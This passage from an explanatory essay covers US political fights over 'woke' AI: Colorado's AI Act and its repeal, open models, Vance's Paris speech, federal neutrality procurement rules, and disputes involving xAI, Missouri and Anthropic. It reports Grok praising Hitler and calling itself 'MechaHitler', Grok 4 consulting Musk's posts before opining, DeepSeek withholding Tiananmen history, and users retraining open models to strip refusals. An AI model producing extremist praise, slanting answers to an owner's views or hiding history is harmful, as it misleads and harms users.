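Sacks's third premise rests mostly on one law. In May 2024 Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). It covered AI systems that make, or play a substantial part in, a "consequential decision" about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which it defined as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age or another protected characteristic.

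The word "impact" worried Sacks. He gave the example of a loan officer who reviews mortgage applications without knowing anyone's race. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two racial groups apply, and the lender's software considers only credit scores and savings. It approves 600 people from group A and 450 from group B, so group B's approval rate is 75% of group A's. Lawyers call this a disparate impact, meaning that the practice burdens one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. US employment regulators have traditionally looked more closely when this ratio is below 80%.

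In a disparate impact case, a lender can usually defend a gap like this by showing that credit scores and savings predict who will repay. The other side can still win by showing that a different method would predict repayment equally well with a smaller gap. For example, if adding applicants' rent payment records raised group B's approval rate to 52% and kept the software's predictions as accurate as before, the ratio would be about 0.87.

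Sacks complained that a developer could be liable even though its model gave a truthful answer. Whether he is right depends on how the developer closes the gap. Using rent records would not make the model's answers less truthful, but a nervous developer might simply lower the estimated risk of every applicant in group B, giving lenders figures it knew to be wrong. A Justice Department official similarly said that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results" (Justice Department, 2026). The statute did not require false results, though fear of a lawsuit could have encouraged them.

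Sacks also overstated what the law required of developers. In December 2025 he asked how they could "know all the ways that their AI model is going to be used", as quoted in Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'*. The law limited their duty to foreseeable risks from "intended and contracted uses". Developers who met its paperwork requirements were also presumed to have taken reasonable care.

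Above all, a chatbot's opinion of Trump is not a consequential decision. The law exempted chatbots that answer questions and make recommendations, unless someone used them as a substantial factor in such a decision. Sacks could have emphasized a condition of this exemption more, which required the chatbot to be subject to a policy against "discriminatory or harmful" content. Colorado was therefore encouraging companies to restrict what chatbots produce, and the wording was vague enough to cover some political speech.

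He could also argue that companies now use one model for many purposes, so retraining a general model to satisfy Colorado's rules on lending might also change its answers about affirmative action. xAI made a similar argument when it sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, saying the law would force changes to Grok's training, fine-tuning, system prompts and outputs (Baker Botts, *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, 2026). This could happen, but it would be easier for a developer to adjust only the lending product.

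The Justice Department joined xAI's side on 24 April. It argued that the law would make companies pay attention to race by trying to prevent unequal results, and that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Both plaintiffs also objected to an exemption for efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The statute's exemption covered widening the pool of applicants or customers, but did not mention choosing among them by race.

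### What replaced it

The 2024 law never took effect. Legislators had delayed it from February to June 2026, and even Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had called it "really problematic", a phrase xAI (2026) quoted in its complaint. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as noted in DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

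Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a lender must tell applicants that it uses automated technology. If the technology contributes to a refusal, the lender must explain its role within 30 days. Applicants can correct false personal data and, where commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider the decision. The new exemption for chatbots, unlike the old one, does not mention discriminatory or harmful content. It applies if nobody markets or intends the chatbot for consequential decisions and its terms forbid such use. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), ordinary discrimination law still applies, and developers and their customers cannot use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims.

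xAI's lawsuit is still open. In April the court barred Weiser from enforcing the old law or its replacement over anything that happens until 14 days after it rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has to make that request within 28 days of Colorado adopting its final regulations, and it had not done so by mid-November. The new law removes the duty that xAI mainly complained about, so the company will probably have to rewrite much of its case.

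Manny Rutinel, a sponsor of the original law, presented it in Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024) as a set of reasonable standards for transparency and accountability. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC regretted the loss of important safety and testing requirements. Supporters never described the original law as a rule about opinions. People who are refused a loan by software often can't tell why, and the case for explaining the decision to them does not depend on any view of DEI.

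The third premise is therefore weak. Sacks identified a real risk that developers would alter predictions to avoid liability, but he applied it to chatbots, which the law mostly did not cover. Colorado has since repealed the duty that created the risk.

### Competition and open models

Sacks wants a single federal standard to replace state AI laws, but in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such laws from a budget bill. MeriTalk reported that Sacks thought many Republicans had refused to support the ban because they were still angry at technology companies for censoring conservatives.

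His other remedy is to have many competing models, including open ones. The developer of an open model publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone can download, retrain and run it on their own computers. In its summary of the November 2025 interview, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) calls open source "America's secret weapon". A month earlier, Sacks had told *All-In* listeners that AI was already "highly decentralized", with eight major Chinese models and five major American companies making closed models.

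Open models are a good answer to refusals and lectures because users can retrain them to stop refusing and lecturing. They also make government control harder, since no official can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. They do less about political slant. If most developers train on similar text, a user may choose among 24 models and find that nearly all lean the same way. Competition helps only if some developers try to build something different and enough people want it. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall thought competition could produce a healthy range of informed political views, or a media system controlled by billionaires.

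The leading open models are also Chinese. Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that threatens state power. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its chatbot refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. That refusal fits Sacks's definition of Orwellian AI much better than anything he has cited from Google or OpenAI, because it hides a historical event and a government required it.

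People can remove some of the censorship from an open model. Part of DeepSeek's came from a filter in its own app, which disappears when people run the model elsewhere. The rest was in the model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on about 300 subjects that China censors, and published the result. Perplexity could do this because it knew which subjects to check. A slight bias in how a model describes Taiwan's history, or compares Chinese and American policy, would be harder to find and remove. On *All-In*, Sacks argued that if anyone discovered a security flaw in an open model, the news would spread very quickly. That is less likely with a political bias, which users may not notice and even researchers struggle to measure.

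## Vance's Paris speech and the federal demand for neutral AI

Vance had complained about biased AI for about a year before he spoke in Paris. In March 2024, soon after the dispute over Gemini's images, he wrote on X that one of AI's biggest risks was "a partisan group of crazy people" using it to spread left-wing bias. His solution was open-source models, which Sacks also favours. At a Senate hearing that July, he observed that the heads of large technology companies kept asking Congress to regulate AI quickly, and worried that the rules would mostly protect those companies from competitors.

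### What Vance said in Paris

On 11 February 2025 Vance raised both complaints at the AI Action Summit, a meeting of national leaders and technology executives. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he made four points: the United States would keep its lead in AI and remain other countries' preferred supplier, governments should avoid excessive regulation, AI must stay free from ideological bias, and the administration's policies would favour workers.

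Vance's evidence for the third point came from Google's Gemini. He recalled image generators "trying to tell us that George Washington was black" and that American soldiers in the First World War were women. He blamed governments, businesses and nonprofits for pushing "ahistorical social agendas" through AI, but his only examples came from one company.

Vance also attacked the European Union's Digital Services Act for its rules on removing content and policing "so-called misinformation". The act does not ban false statements that are otherwise legal, but it requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover, so a cautious one might well remove lawful posts.

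Vance accepted that some protection online is necessary. He said that stopping a predator from reaching a child is quite different from stopping an adult from reading "an opinion that the government thinks is misinformation". Few people would disagree about those two cases, but harder ones fall between them, such as a chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date or encourages a suicidal adult.

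Vance wanted politicians to consider whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the company when a large company asks for one. The answer depends on the rule. A compulsory $1 million audit would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million a year, but a negligible share of Google's. A rule that applied only to the largest developers would give smaller companies an advantage.

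The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised the speech as a rejection of "speech-limiting" European regulation. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the summit that AI needed people's confidence and had to be safe. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's final statement. Deseret News (2025) reported that Vance had called content moderation "authoritarian censorship", though in the transcript he says only that American AI will not become a tool for such censorship. He did not say whether a private company's own rules would count as censorship.

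### Two promises in one sentence

Vance promised that the administration would ensure American AI systems "are free from ideological bias" and "never restrict our citizens' right to free speech". A government could try to keep this promise in two ways. It could leave developers alone, stop officials from pressing them about political content and let people choose among models with different outlooks. Or it could require models to be neutral, in which case an official has to define neutrality and decide whether a model meets the definition.

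Leaving developers alone protects speech but does not remove bias. A church could train a chatbot to defend its teaching on abortion, and a trade union could train one to argue for strikes. Requiring neutrality might reduce bias, but it would make the church and the union change what their chatbots say. Vance next said that Americans can be trusted to debate "in the open marketplace of ideas", which is an argument for leaving developers alone.

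A law requiring all chatbots to be neutral would probably violate the First Amendment if a chatbot's answers count as its developer's speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited how social media companies could moderate posts. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a state may not interfere with private speech to produce its own idea of ideological balance. Courts have not settled whether chatbot answers are developers' speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's answers as speech.

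*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Vance still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. But the administration also began to require neutrality in the AI it buys.

### The July 2025 order

Under the AI Action Plan that Sacks co-wrote, agencies were to buy models only from developers who keep them free from "top-down ideological bias". Trump signed an order to that effect the day the plan came out. Sacks wrote on X that when asked how to define "woke", he had said there was only one person to call, Christopher Rufo, the activist who led the campaign against diversity programmes.

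Under the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only language models developed according to two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
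- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

A company that breaks these terms and fails to fix the problem in a reasonable time can lose its contract and have to pay for removing the model. The order does not cover what companies sell to the public, and Trump wrote in it that the government should hesitate to regulate private models.

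Two details considerably weaken the neutrality principle. It forbids only judgments that developers build in on purpose. Much of the left-wing slant that researchers measured in 2025 was probably unplanned, so a model could lean left on most subjects and still comply. The principle also allows developers to be openly partisan. The order directed the budget office to let companies comply by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or test results, so a company could sell the government a conservative or progressive model as long as users could see the instructions.

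Disclosure is the part of the order that best reconciles Vance's two promises, because it lets users see what the developer intended without requiring the government to approve it. It is much less useful against bias that nobody wrote down.

The order's rules would not directly cover its first example of woke AI, an image generator that changed the race of the Founding Fathers. The rules apply to models that produce text, and agencies only have to consider whether to extend them to other kinds of models.

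### From the order to contracts

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gave agencies the details on 11 December. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal spending. His guidance requires agencies to ask each seller for a policy on acceptable uses, a summary of the model and its training, instructions for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

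For sensitive uses, such as when the public will talk to the model, agencies may also request system prompts, a description of the content that filters block, and the results of the seller's own bias tests. They may ask about changes the developer made to satisfy any government other than the federal one, including those of Colorado and the EU.

The guidance exempts national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to follow it for those systems where feasible. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

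The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, went further in a draft clause of March 2026. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026) would let the agency test a seller's model at any time for "unsolicited ideological content", using questions and methods it would not have to disclose. The draft also left out the exception for judgments that users can see. A June redraft made the duty stricter still, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* by Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) of the law firm Jenner & Block.

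Companies objected to the rule. A contractors' association told GSA that firms that only resell or run someone else's model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Palantir asked the agency to withdraw the rule.

GSA then dropped most of it. According to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026), the final clause no longer bans "partisan or ideological judgments" and only requires sellers to make "reasonable efforts" to build an accurate, objective model that indicates uncertainty. GSA kept its right to test for ideological content and can suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October, and the law firm Wiley expects a formal rulemaking to follow (*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

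| Text | Ban on built-in ideological judgments | Names DEI as a dogma | Exception for judgments users can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| GSA draft, March 2026 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GSA final clause, autumn 2026 | No | No | Not needed |

The Pentagon followed the order more closely. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that on 20 October its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told buyers that compliance was mandatory and gave them template language they could adapt to each purchase. A company selling the same model through both routes could therefore face a firm neutrality rule in one contract and a general duty of accuracy in another.

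### Whose ideas count as bias?

The order names no right-wing dogma. It lists critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism among DEI ideas, and treats "incorporation" of such concepts as part of the problem. A defender can reply that the words "such as DEI" present DEI only as an example, that the ban on partisan judgments applies to both sides, and that Vought left DEI out when he restated the principle.

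That reply addresses the wording, but the order's list can still conflict with the duty to be truthful. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 80,000 fictitious job applications to large American companies. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about two percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. A user who asks whether hiring discrimination still exists should hear about this study, which has "systemic discrimination" in its title. An official could use the list to call that answer ideological, even though it would be correct under the order's first principle.

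There is also no agreed test for neutrality. A model can give equal space to both sides of a dispute over the minimum wage, where the disagreement is partly about values. Giving equal space to the claim that fraud decided the 2020 election would break the truth-seeking principle. Someone has to decide which kind of question each one is, and people disagree about that. The technologist Neil Sahota, quoted by Michigan Public, wondered whether a statement about the importance of measles vaccination now counted as political.

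In The American Bazaar, Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, called ideological neutrality "really just unworkable". He expected AI companies to keep changing their speech to suit whoever held power. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thought GSA's retreat reflected the same problem. She welcomed it with "Hallelujah", which appears in the headline of Will (2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the same reporter she approved of testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She feared officials could use the phrase to reject companies whose content they disliked.

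### Can a buyer choose a model's politics?

Supporters of the order answer that the government is only deciding what to buy. Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* reproduces a post in which Rufo praised the order on these grounds. On this view, an agency that needs summaries of tax law has no use for a chatbot that gives unrequested opinions on gender, and nobody has a right to sell the agency one.

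The law partly supports this. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The Court held that the government may decide what its money pays for but may not use that money to control what recipients say elsewhere. In 1996 it held that officials generally may not end a contract because the contractor criticized them.

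Whether the order stays within these limits depends on how a company complies. Giving federal customers a separate system prompt would leave everyone else's chatbot unchanged, but retraining the general model would probably change the public's chatbot too, which was xAI's complaint about Colorado's law. AP's *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) argued that the order encourages companies to censor their chatbots and compared it to China's approach. China's rules differ greatly in that they bind every public chatbot, but a company that wants to keep federal business may act as if the American rules did too.

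The money so far is smaller than this argument suggests. Sahota spoke of potentially hundreds of billions of dollars in future contracts, but OpenAI sold its chatbot to agencies for $1 and xAI charged 42 cents. Companies are more likely to be thinking of later contracts and the government's other powers over them, such as export controls. Pressure of this kind would be jawboning, and probably as hard to prove as it was in *Murthy v. Missouri*.

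### Grok

On 8 July 2025, two weeks before Trump signed the order, Grok's account on X praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about a person's surname. Days earlier, xAI had added an instruction for Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The company deleted that line and apologized. It blamed an update, which it said had reactivated old instructions for 16 hours and led Grok to echo extremist posts. One of those instructions was not to worry about offending people who were politically correct.

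Musk's own views also affected Grok's answers. When a user asked that week about the biggest threat to Western civilization, Grok named polarization driven by misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The New York Times reported that the next day's version named low birth rates. Users also found that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before giving an opinion on Israel and the Palestinians. xAI confirmed this and told the model to reach its own conclusions.

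These are better documented examples of deliberate political adjustment than anything Sacks or Andreessen offered about OpenAI, but it is less clear that they would violate the order. xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, so users could read the instruction about political incorrectness. Nobody seems to have told Grok to look up Musk's opinions, so that bias was apparently unintentional. The praise of Hitler plainly fails any test of truthfulness, but xAI corrected the problem, as the order allows.

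The Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million six days after Grok's Hitler posts. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) wrote that agencies kept expanding their use of Grok even after civil society groups, including her own, complained to the budget office that it was neither objective nor neutral. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh", but Hickok found no sign of any. She also objected that sellers test their own models and that agencies need only amend existing contracts where practicable, which spares most large developers for now.

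Grok's record gave officials an obvious case against a right-leaning product, and they did not pursue it. This does not prove that they favour Musk, since they did not publicly punish any other company under the order either.

### Missouri's letters to AI companies

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, Missouri's Republican attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about an article whose author had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Three had put Trump last. Bailey called such answers deceptive, demanded internal records on how the companies trained their chatbots, and suggested that they might lose their legal protection for content that others create. He wrote to Microsoft even though, as The Verge noted, its chatbot had declined to give a ranking.

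Bailey relied on Missouri's consumer protection law. He would have had a reasonable case if a company had advertised a neutral chatbot while secretly instructing it to disparage Trump, because the advertising would have been false, but he offered no evidence of such an instruction. A ranking of presidents on antisemitism is a matter of opinion, and the companies could not have satisfied him without changing what their chatbots said about Trump.

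This is much closer to what Vance warned against in Paris than to what he promised. Bailey, a government official, treated an opinion as misinformation and used his legal powers against the companies that carried it. His office had also led the lawsuit accusing the Biden administration of jawboning social media companies. Missouri was not buying anything, so the argument that a customer may choose its product does not justify his actions.

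### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The charge of wokeness came up again in early 2026, in a dispute that had little to do with political slant. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract but would not allow the military to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted contracts to permit any lawful use. In his AI strategy that January, he also told the department not to use models with ideological "tuning" that made them less truthful.

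Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. On 27 February Trump told all agencies to stop using its products and called the company a "radical left, woke company". Hegseth declared it a risk to the military's supply chain, a label that can also cut a company off from defence contractors. The government relied on procurement security laws for this, not the order on woke AI.

A week later GSA published its March draft, which would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred models from refusing requests because of a seller's own policies. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had objected to the first of these terms in its dispute with the Pentagon.

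The Pentagon had a serious argument that did not involve politics. A military that depends on a supplier's model does not want the supplier to decide which lawful operations it may carry out. The Pentagon could have bought from another company. Calling Anthropic woke did not strengthen its argument. Neither of Anthropic's limits favours a party, and many conservatives oppose government surveillance of Americans.

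Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the measures. She found that the government had probably punished the company for publicly criticizing the government's position, which the First Amendment forbids. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate supply-chain designation while it considered the case.
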